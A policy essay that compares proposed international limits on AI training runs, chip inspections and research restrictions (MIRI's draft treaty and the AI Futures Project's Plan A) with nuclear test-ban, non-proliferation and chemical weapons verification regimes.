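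Besides registration, chip makers would face inspectors tracking each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. The United States and China could also jointly limit how many AI chips the industry makes each year. These rules could burden NVIDIA and TSMC much more than the ban on large training runs.

The limit is so low partly because developers might combine many small sites to carry out one large training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a treaty has to regulate smaller computing sites, finding undeclared ones becomes the weakest part of its enforcement.

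Inspectors also have to learn what the declared chips are doing, and some methods intrude more on the owners' privacy than others. Reading the code would reveal a lot, including information inspectors have no right to see. Chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so Scher and Thiergart suggest the less intrusive option of slowing the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still run models for customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together, and nobody would need to see the code. Most of the other methods in their review need years of development. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how chips are being used, the owner has to switch them off.

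### Why MIRI would restrict research

Controls on chips don't prevent anyone from publishing a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both computation and algorithms, so a treaty that limits only one lets progress continue through the other. As algorithms improve, inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters, until even home computers become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

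Gradual progress would at least give some warning. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need very little computation.

Barnett concludes that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic for a compute limit set well below the dangerous level. A tenfold margin would last about two years at the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, though less than seven months at sixtyfold, the highest rate Barnett cites. The case for limiting research is therefore strong for a treaty meant to last decades, but weaker for one meant to gain a few years.

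Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would divide this work into controlled research, which scientists could do under supervision, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The list of approved techniques for mid-sized runs would help inspectors enforce these rules.

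These restrictions apply to individual scientists. American and Chinese officials could interview them, monitor where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. They expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted work. Monitoring a group of that size is conceivable, but it would still involve questioning many people about their ideas.

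### Objections to restricting research

It would be hard to say which research is dangerous. A new design might bring superintelligence closer by learning from less data, but also be safer because people can understand it more easily. The MIRI draft sets up a division to answer questions about such cases, but gives it little guidance beyond the words "materially advance toward ASI". A cautious university lawyer would probably tell a scientist with such a design to work on something else. Supporters could reply that it is worth losing a few projects to avoid extinction, which is true if the danger is as great as they believe.

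In the United States, a ban on publishing would also raise a constitutional problem. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have done so after the government tried in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. Nuclear weapons are an imperfect precedent, because thousands of companies and universities already use the methods behind current AI. Scher and colleagues also mention the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to voluntary limits on some especially dangerous experiments with DNA. Those biologists gave up much less than researchers would by abandoning the central aim of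 their field.

Governments might also do the research in secret. Barnett concedes that a state unwilling to admit inspectors to its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open its classified research programmes. Even an honest state would then struggle to prove that it had no such programme. He answers, in part, that only a fairly small group of researchers can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited the best of them. This way of detecting secret research will stop working if AI systems can do the research themselves, because a government would no longer need to recruit anyone.

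Critics also fear that governments would abuse the power to track chips and question scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen, and suggest limiting the scope of each authority and being more open about its use. But they argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might end up in control of it. This argument is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, since the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

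### Plan A and open research

The AI Futures Project would make public much of the research that MIRI wants to suppress. Its July 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan is an alternative to a ban on large training runs because it lets developers train larger models at an agreed pace, but it relies on even wider monitoring.

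The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones and put them all in data centres that both sides can audit. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 of the world's roughly 20 million chips. If each were as fast as an H100, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days, which would break any of the lower limits on training runs. The gap matters less under Plan A because the open projects continue to advance. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

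*AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes that research take place in separate data centres, where almost everything would be public. Anyone could see the code and experiments, and rent chips there to test the newest models. Only the models' parameters, some of the data and a few other details would stay secret. Outside scientists could then check companies' safety claims. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since their competitors would see each discovery immediately.

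*Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence essay by a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, describes how far current practice is from full openness. For a recent report on the risks from AI companies' models, METR had to justify each question it asked the companies, and they could redact what they had told it. The essay also admits that full openness would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China.

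Openness would also help anyone running a secret project. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under its Plan A, compared with 14 per cent if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. To prevent new algorithmic secrets from being developed, the plan mainly relies on the United States and China limiting how fast companies improve their methods. So Plan A also restricts research, by regulating companies and banning particular methods as they appear. Scientists could still discuss the work openly, which is a much lighter burden on them, but the two governments would have to agree on each ban after the idea was already public.

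Plan A goes furthest beyond the MIRI draft in its rules on use. Data centres that serve customers could run only approved models and would have to keep records of high-risk uses, such as designing chip-making equipment or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Ordinary customers could have more privacy, but only older models could run without any records. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, notes that the plan caps unrecorded use worldwide at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about a fifteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. It warns that governments could read almost everything people do with AI, and that nothing in the plan would force them to keep their privacy promises.

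In a reply, one of the plan's creators said it would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without its ban on new advanced models with published parameters. That is a large concession, and a drafter should accept it. He also argued that every other plan except a complete halt would make surveillance worse. He may be right, but that leaves open who would stop a government from removing the protections later.

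| Rules on | MIRI draft | Plan A | Newly bound | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Registers and inspects clusters above 16 H100s | Puts nearly all AI chips in jointly audited sites | Chip makers and owners of small clusters | Trade secrets, delays and lost sales |
| Research | Prohibits some topics and supervises others | Publishes frontier research and bans some methods | Scientists under MIRI, mainly companies under Plan A | Free inquiry under MIRI, intellectual property under Plan A |
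| Use | Leaves existing models alone | Allows only approved models and records risky uses | Mostly users under Plan A | Privacy |

Kokotajlo expects the equipment to add just 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. He and his colleagues still see only a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A.

### A narrow ban with wide monitoring

Even with its additions, the MIRI draft prohibits only a small class of training runs. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would never come near the limit, but it might have to register a server, and its supplier would need permission to move the chips. The monitoring has to be wide because inspectors can confirm that nobody is carrying out a forbidden run only if they know about all the hardware that could do it. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise depends on monitoring a large civilian industry. Supporters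 who call a training-run treaty narrow are describing what it forbids, but a university that has to register its only AI server may reasonably consider the treaty broad.

If states waited until a dangerous model existed, they would need even wider monitoring, because they would have to control inference as well. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its developer could never prove that no copies remained. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore argues for preventing such models from ever being trained. This is a good argument for a training ban, even though the ban needs many other measures to support it, because the alternative is to monitor how everybody uses AI.

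### When a bare limit is enough

States might agree to limit training runs, and to the chip inspections needed to check compliance, but refuse restrictions on research or use. Such a treaty could still gain valuable time if the limit were well below the dangerous level and AI systems could not yet do most AI research. It would gain more time if new methods turned out to depend on large runs. Governments could use that time to develop less intrusive inspections and find out how much a compute limit slows progress.

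A limit on training runs alone could fail within months if it is set close to the dangerous level, or if AI can already automate AI research. It would also push companies towards inference and better algorithms, which the treaty does not restrict.

A reasonable compromise is to begin with the training limit and the chip register, and set a date, perhaps two years later, for deciding about research. Restrictions on research do the most damage to freedom and are the hardest to verify, so governments should have better evidence before adopting them. But they can't put off the decision indefinitely, because rules written for human scientists will have little effect once AI systems do the research.

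## Comparing with nuclear treaties

Nuclear treaties also combine a narrow ban with wide monitoring of a civilian industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most states from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets them run nuclear power stations under inspection. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits the size of underground nuclear tests and is the closest precedent for a cap on the size of training runs.

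### A banned device, an inspected material and a protected use

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, has only eleven short articles. Articles I and II ban a device. States that already have nuclear weapons may not pass them on, and no other party may make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The phrase "other nuclear explosive devices" covers bombs that a government says are for peaceful uses, such as digging canals. Article III requires inspections, called safeguards, of the uranium and plutonium in all of a non-nuclear state's peaceful activities. Article IV protects the "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a state keeps to the ban.

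The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't define a nuclear weapon. This has mattered little because inspectors look for the material a bomb needs. The draft AI treaties similarly leave superintelligence vague and rely on measuring computation.

The definition of the "special fissionable material" that inspectors track is not in the NPT but in the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections. The statute lists plutonium-239, uranium-233, and enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of easily split atoms than natural uranium does. The IAEA's board can add other materials. This is much easier than amending the NPT, which takes a majority of all parties, including every recognised nuclear power and every state on the IAEA's board. A compute treaty should likewise keep its compute threshold out of the main text.

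Article III also bars parties from supplying a non-nuclear state with fissionable material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to produce it, unless the material comes under safeguards. That phrase excludes ordinary pumps and valves. A rule on chip exports would need a similar phrase to distinguish AI chips from those in games consoles.

### How the IAEA chose its working numbers

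Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA decides how much missing material would matter. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The table gives the main values from the IAEA's glossary, as cited in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). The last column converts them into total weight.

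| Material | Significant quantity | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 28 kg at 90 per cent, 125 kg at 20 per cent |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 380 kg at 19.75 per cent, 1.5 tonnes at 5 per cent |

Physics sets the general size of these numbers, but officials chose the exact values. Uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent hardly differs from uranium enriched to 20 per cent, yet its significant quantity is three times as large. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about who might be building the bomb. Moore warns against treating a significant quantity as the minimum needed for a weapon.

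The significant quantity determines how often inspectors visit, so that nobody can divert that much material between two visits. Countries may lawfully hold more. Japan, for example, keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, about a thousand significant quantities. The significant quantity is therefore more like the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft than the 10^24 FLOP threshold at which training becomes illegal.

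Even this modest number is hard to change. If the IAEA halved the value for plutonium to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore says its chronic shortage of money makes any such change a political dispute. The values for uranium have stayed the same since 1980, which governments can accept because a bomb needs about as much uranium as it did then. A compute treaty, however, would have to lower its monitoring threshold repeatedly, and each reduction would add sites to inspect and raise costs.

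### The secret plants that inspectors missed

Under the standard agreements of the 1970s, each state declared its nuclear material and the IAEA checked the declaration. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant covered by these agreements. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret plants instead, and inspectors missed them. Some of Iraq's secret work took place in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after defeating it in the Gulf War of 1991.

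Baker says the negotiators left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, doubted that many states could build a complete set of facilities alone, and thought that no government would let inspectors go wherever they liked. After Iraq, states agreed on stronger arrangements called Additional Protocols, which give inspectors more information and access at short notice. But each state had to accept its own protocol, and some never did. In 2021, 132 states had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

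An AI treaty that let inspectors visit only declared data centres would repeat the mistake of early nuclear inspections, which focused on declared sites. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, governments needed about six years to write the model text for the Additional Protocols, and AI is moving too fast to wait that long. Inspectors should have the right to visit undeclared sites from the first day, even if they rarely use it.

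### A cap of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty bans the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia) from testing a nuclear weapon with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, the two sides wrote the text in about three weeks and left a blank for the yield limit, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev filled in at their summit (*On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, 2007).

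Accounts differ on how the United States and the Soviet Union chose the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. Timerbaev heard from a former aide to Henry Kissinger that the American military wanted 600 kilotons, that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and that Nixon then insisted on 150. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Nixon proposed 100 and Kissinger raised it to 150 because the US defence secretary would accept nothing lower. In both versions, the leaders were bargaining over what their weapons programmes could tolerate, and neither government had calculated a yield above which tests became dangerous.

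Soviet officials first wanted a yearly quota of one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. Their negotiators dropped the idea, partly because it would have required very strict monitoring, whereas a single yield limit was much easier to check.

The cap didn't take effect until 1976, and both governments were free to test larger weapons in the meantime. The United States tested prototypes with roughly two to seven times the permitted yield, which gave its designers the data they needed for the next generation of warheads. An AI treaty with a late starting date would invite a similar rush. The cap also mattered less as technology improved. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, and engineers learned to predict the yield of a large weapon from smaller tests, as AI developers now use small training runs to predict the results of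 large ones.

The treaty left explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals and creating gas storage, to a separate agreement. That agreement took 18 months to negotiate, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its programme of peaceful explosions, but nobody could distinguish one from a weapons test, so the negotiators gave both the same limit of 150 kilotons. A group of simultaneous explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons if observers could confirm that each one stayed under 150. The observers could not examine the explosive device.

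Drafters of an AI treaty could copy both rules. If inspectors can't tell exempt training from forbidden training, the same limit should apply to both. A cap on the total for a group of related runs would close a gap in the current drafts, which limit each run but not the number of runs.

### The dispute over yields

Seismic stations all over the world could detect a 150-kiloton explosion. The difficulty was to measure it accurately. Seismologists recorded the strength of the waves, called the magnitude, and converted it into kilotons with a formula based on earlier explosions of known yield:

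Magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakened them much less, so the same explosion looked larger there. American scientists had known about the problem since 1965, when an 80-kiloton test in Alaska appeared to be 300 kilotons when measured with the Nevada formula.

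In 1977, a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed to be corrected downward. To avoid underestimating any test, it chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. The correction is made on a logarithmic scale, so if a Soviet site needed the same correction as the test site in Alaska, a factor of 3.75, half of it would still leave every estimate at almost double the true yield. A legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 290 kilotons.

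From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the American correction was at fault. With the best estimate of that correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but by no more than random error would explain if all the tests were legal. Van der Vink's and Paine's employers, a seismology consortium and an environmental group, had both set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union and had an interest in showing that seismology worked. However, the US Congress's technology office agreed in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as good as the method the government preferred.

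Officials also misdescribed the random error in seismic estimates. The estimates were supposedly accurate within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of those for a 150-kiloton test would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to be at 150. But a 300-kiloton test had only a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring more than 600. The chance that two such tests would both look legal was one in 1,600.

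President Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX, in which engineers put a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how quickly the explosion crushes the cable. In 1988, each country let the other measure one of its tests. CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while distant Soviet instruments measured it at 140. The excess was within CORRTEX's margin of error, and neither government complained.

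The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after a new protocol settled how to measure the yields of tests. By then, the two countries had carried out roughly 500 tests since the cap took effect in 1976. The protocol provides for seismic and cable measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons and inspections of those above 35, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

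### What this means for measuring training runs

The cap survived 14 years of unreliable measurement, which is encouraging. But the dispute soured relations, and van der Vink and Paine think American officials prolonged it to avoid a complete ban on testing. Opponents of an AI treaty could exploit vague rules for counting FLOP in the same way.

Suppose inspectors learn at American data centres that chips usually reach 40 per cent of their top speed, then apply that figure to a Chinese site where the chips reach only 25 per cent. They would estimate that a legal run of 7 × 10^23 FLOP had used 1.1 × 10^24, and would wrongly report a violation of MIRI's limit. To prevent this, each country could run a job of known size on each type of chip while the other's inspectors watched, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests in 1988.

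Inspectors should also report their best estimate, without secretly adding a margin for caution as the Air Force's panel did. If governments want a margin, they can set a lower limit openly and apply it to everyone.

Using several methods helps if their errors are independent. If *Z* methods each have an error factor of *K*, their combined error factor is

F = e^(ln *K* / √*Z*)

Combining three methods that are each accurate within a factor of two gives an estimate accurate within a factor of 1.5. For a training run, inspectors could combine estimates based on the size of the model and its data, the activity of the chips, and the electricity used. But if the developer supplied all three sets of records, it could falsify them together.

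The nuclear treaty also allowed each side one or two slight, accidental breaches of the limit a year, under what negotiators called the "whoops" clause. An AI treaty could likewise excuse accidental breaches of a few per cent, since so little extra computation adds almost nothing to a model's abilities.

However, cheating on a single training run would be more tempting than cheating on a single nuclear test. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor-of-two error because they thought that one excessive test would bring the Soviet Union little advantage and that a series of them would be detected. One successful training run could produce the superintelligence that the treaty is meant to prevent, so inspectors may not get the chance to measure a second run.

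CORRTEX also could not find secret tests. It could measure only tests that the other side had announced, because it needed a hole drilled beforehand. Similarly, monitoring devices on AI chips could measure a declared training run very accurately but would detect nothing at a site that inspectors didn't know about.

### Are AI chips like fissile material?

| Question | NPT | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Training-run treaty |
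|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scarce input? | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Yes, but the treaty doesn't track it | Advanced AI chips |
| Does physics fix the dangerous amount? | Roughly | No, leaders bargained over it | No, and it falls every year |
| Can others detect a violation from a distance? | Sometimes | Usually | They can find large sites but can't see what the chips are doing |
| Does everyone face the same rule? | No, five states may keep their weapons | Yes, both parties do | The limit is the same, but some already have much better models |
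| What do those who abstain receive? | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament | The other side's restraint | Still open |

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, makes the most detailed case for the comparison. Nuclear and AI treaties both have to cover governments and companies, protect secrets, and track equipment or materials that have many legitimate uses. Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because there are far fewer chipmakers than companies that mine and process uranium.

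But the world's 20 million AI chips would make well over a million groups of 16, the size at which MIRI's register begins, while the IAEA has a little more than 200,000 significant quantities under safeguards. Civilian demand for chips is also harder to separate from the dangerous use. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to only about 3 to 5 per cent, which nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further, but the chips companies use to answer customers' questions can usually train a frontier model too. The nearest equivalent to reactor fuel would be chips with deliberately slowed connections.

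Counting chips also reveals less than weighing plutonium. If a state secretly makes a bomb, some plutonium will be missing from its stockpile. But a company could use its chips for a forbidden training run in June and for customers in July, and every chip would still be there. Secret uranium plants can release particles that inspectors detect in samples taken nearby, but chips leave no such trace. Baker notes that inspectors may need to check code, chips or models directly, which nuclear treaties never required.

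The amount needed is also far less stable for AI than for nuclear weapons. A good designer can build a bomb with less plutonium than a beginner needs, but the computation needed for a given AI capability halves in less than eight months if methods improve threefold a year.

Baker still concludes that most of the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame, if governments prepare. Governments would need an affordable way to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an incomplete inspection system that they could strengthen quickly. There are good precedents for protecting secrets. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through soft covers that hid the warheads' design.

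Baker also estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards. That estimate applies to very large training runs in data centres, and the number of AI chips has grown enormously since 2023. The estimate therefore supports a treaty with a high threshold better than one that registers every group of 16 chips.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, while nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty based on safety tests, but a weaker one to a compute limit, because inspectors can physically check chips, electricity and running time. Those measurements can't show whether the limit is low enough, however.

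### Unequal rules and the states outside

The NPT recognises only five nuclear powers, the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they receive access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The promise has no deadline, and all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons.

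This bargain remains a source of conflict. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran, and those of 2015 and 2022 also failed over regional issues (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses (Khotcholava, 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*). The treaty can survive such failures because its basic rules don't need regular updating. But a compute limit would soon be too loose if the countries bound by it could not agree to change it.

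MIRI's draft would also divide countries by date, since companies could keep models finished before the treaty but not train better ones. A country without a leading AI company would give up the chance to have one, although it could still use foreign models. When governments negotiated nuclear safeguards, the nuclear powers eased complaints about a similar divide by offering their own commercial plants for inspection. MIRI's draft would require more of the powerful states, because American and Chinese data centres would face the same limits and inspections as everyone else's.

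India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four now have nuclear weapons. According to Baker, no state has acquired them while it was a party, though seven tried. Comparing members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect, because governments that badly wanted the bomb had good reason to stay out and most members never wanted one.

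Staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has also brought some advantages. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA inspects only particular materials, sites and equipment in India, Israel and Pakistan, while non-nuclear states have to declare all of theirs. In 2008, the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with India even though it had not accepted full inspections.

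The NPT remained useful with four nuclear-armed states outside it, but a ban on superintelligence could fail because of a single country. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last only a couple of years before another country caught up. They propose offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted work, and pressuring those that refuse, for example through sanctions. The concentration of the chip industry would make that pressure more effective, but only against states that had not stockpiled chips. North Korea tested its first bomb more than three years after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT, whereas a state that left an AI treaty with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run within weeks.

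## Comparing with the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the AI problem than nuclear treaties are in one respect, which is that it has to deal with ordinary commercial goods. An army can make a chemical weapon from goods that factories sell by the tonne, and the chips and data behind a dangerous training run are also widely sold, whereas nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few rare materials. The convention entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 parties. It combines a rule about purpose with three lists of chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections.

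### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". This covers many common substances. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as fuelling rockets with a toxic chemical.

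Waterworks add chlorine to drinking water to kill germs. At a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, a plant that treats 300 million litres a day needs about 220 tonnes of chlorine a year. Chlorine can kill people, so it is a toxic chemical, but water treatment is a peaceful purpose and 220 tonnes is a reasonable amount for it. A cylinder of the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army takes it from the plant to drop on a town. OPCW investigators blamed Syria's air force for an attack of this kind on Douma in 2018.

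Quantity can also be evidence of purpose. If the waterworks kept 5,000 tonnes of chlorine, its managers would have to explain why they needed more than 20 years' supply.

### Three lists for inspectors

Inspectors can't tell from the purpose rule which of the world's chemical plants to visit, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, explains how they differ. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, and states developed or used them mainly as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but companies don't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that companies make in large quantities.

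The table gives the yearly amounts above which a site must declare its work and those above which it may receive routine inspections. Most of these amounts appear in the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*.

| Chemicals | Example | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g for research or medicine, any amount for protection | Any declared production site |
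| Schedule 2, in three groups | Thiodiglycol, found in some inks | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, for making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |
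| Chlorine | | No limit | No limit |

Plants that make unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals must report because some could switch to making weapons. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*.

Chlorine is neither organic nor on any of the Convention's schedules, so a factory can make 100,000 tonnes of it without declaring it. Phosgene, another poison gas of the First World War, is in Schedule 3. Negotiators probably left chlorine out because so many plants make and use it that inspectors would have learned very little from the declarations.

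The rules for sarin are much stricter. *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. Most production must take place at one small facility per country, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. One other approved site may make up to 10 kg a year for protection, and further sites may each make up to 10 kg a year for research or medicine.

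The Chemical Weapons Convention's quantity limits determine who must report, but its ban on weapons applies to any amount. A university laboratory that makes 50 grams of sarin a year for medical research doesn't have to declare it to the OPCW, although in Britain it would need a licence and a visit from government experts. An army that makes the same amount to use against people breaks the convention.

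The convention's lists of chemicals and its purpose rule each make up for a weakness in the other. A chemist could escape a ban based only on lists by slightly altering a listed molecule, while inspectors would have nothing definite to count if the convention had only the purpose rule.

### How Novichok joined Schedule 1

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents before the convention entered into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, but the original schedules did not list them. In March 2018, somebody used one in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The attack violated the convention even though Novichok agents were not on the schedules, because murder is not a permitted purpose for any chemical.

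The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia made its own proposal. In April 2019, Russia and Burundi each objected to one of the executive council's decisions on the proposals, so all the parties had to consider the proposals at their yearly conference, according to CBW Events (2019). Russia later suggested changes to its proposal, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019.

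Costanzi Research reports that the amendment took effect on 7 June 2020, which was 27 months after the attack and almost 20 months after the first proposal. It added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, and was the first change to the schedules since 1997, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

Using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal before the amendment, which added duties to declare it and accept inspections. The Wire reported that the ban on Novichok would come into effect within 180 days, but the toxicologist Alastair Hay, quoted in the same report, described the change more accurately when he said the OPCW "can now keep tabs on these chemicals".

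### Would a purpose test work for AI?

A purpose test works poorly for AI because a developer could create a dangerous system while pursuing a harmless aim. Anyone who makes sarin knows that it kills, but the developer of a large general model can't be sure in advance what it will be able to do. A purpose test would cover companies that openly aim for superintelligence, such as Meta, which set up a division called Superintelligence Labs in 2025. But a company could easily rename such a project to avoid the test.

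The convention also allows for some accidental production. A factory that unavoidably produces a Schedule 1 chemical as a by-product doesn't count as a weapons plant if that chemical makes up no more than 3 per cent of its output and inspectors can visit. Even one accidental superintelligence might be unmanageable, unlike a small amount of nerve agent in a waste tank. The MIRI draft therefore limits training runs by size, whatever their purpose, and presumes a forbidden aim only when a developer breaks the limits.

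The part of the criterion about types and quantities is more useful for AI, especially for policing exemptions. Suppose a treaty exempts speech transcription, and earlier transcribers took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a company asked to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a new one, inspectors could refuse because the amount didn't fit the purpose, without having to prove what the company intended. A company with a good reason for such a large run could present results from smaller models showing that more computation helps.

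Drafters should also keep the ban separate from the reporting thresholds, as the convention does. The ban on superintelligence in Article I of the MIRI draft resembles the convention's general rule. But Article IV allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP "without oversight or approval" and doesn't state that the ban still applies to them. A developer who found a way to build something dangerous with very little computation might claim that Article IV made it legal. Adding a sentence stating that the ban applies to training runs of any size would prevent this.

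### Why lists work better for molecules

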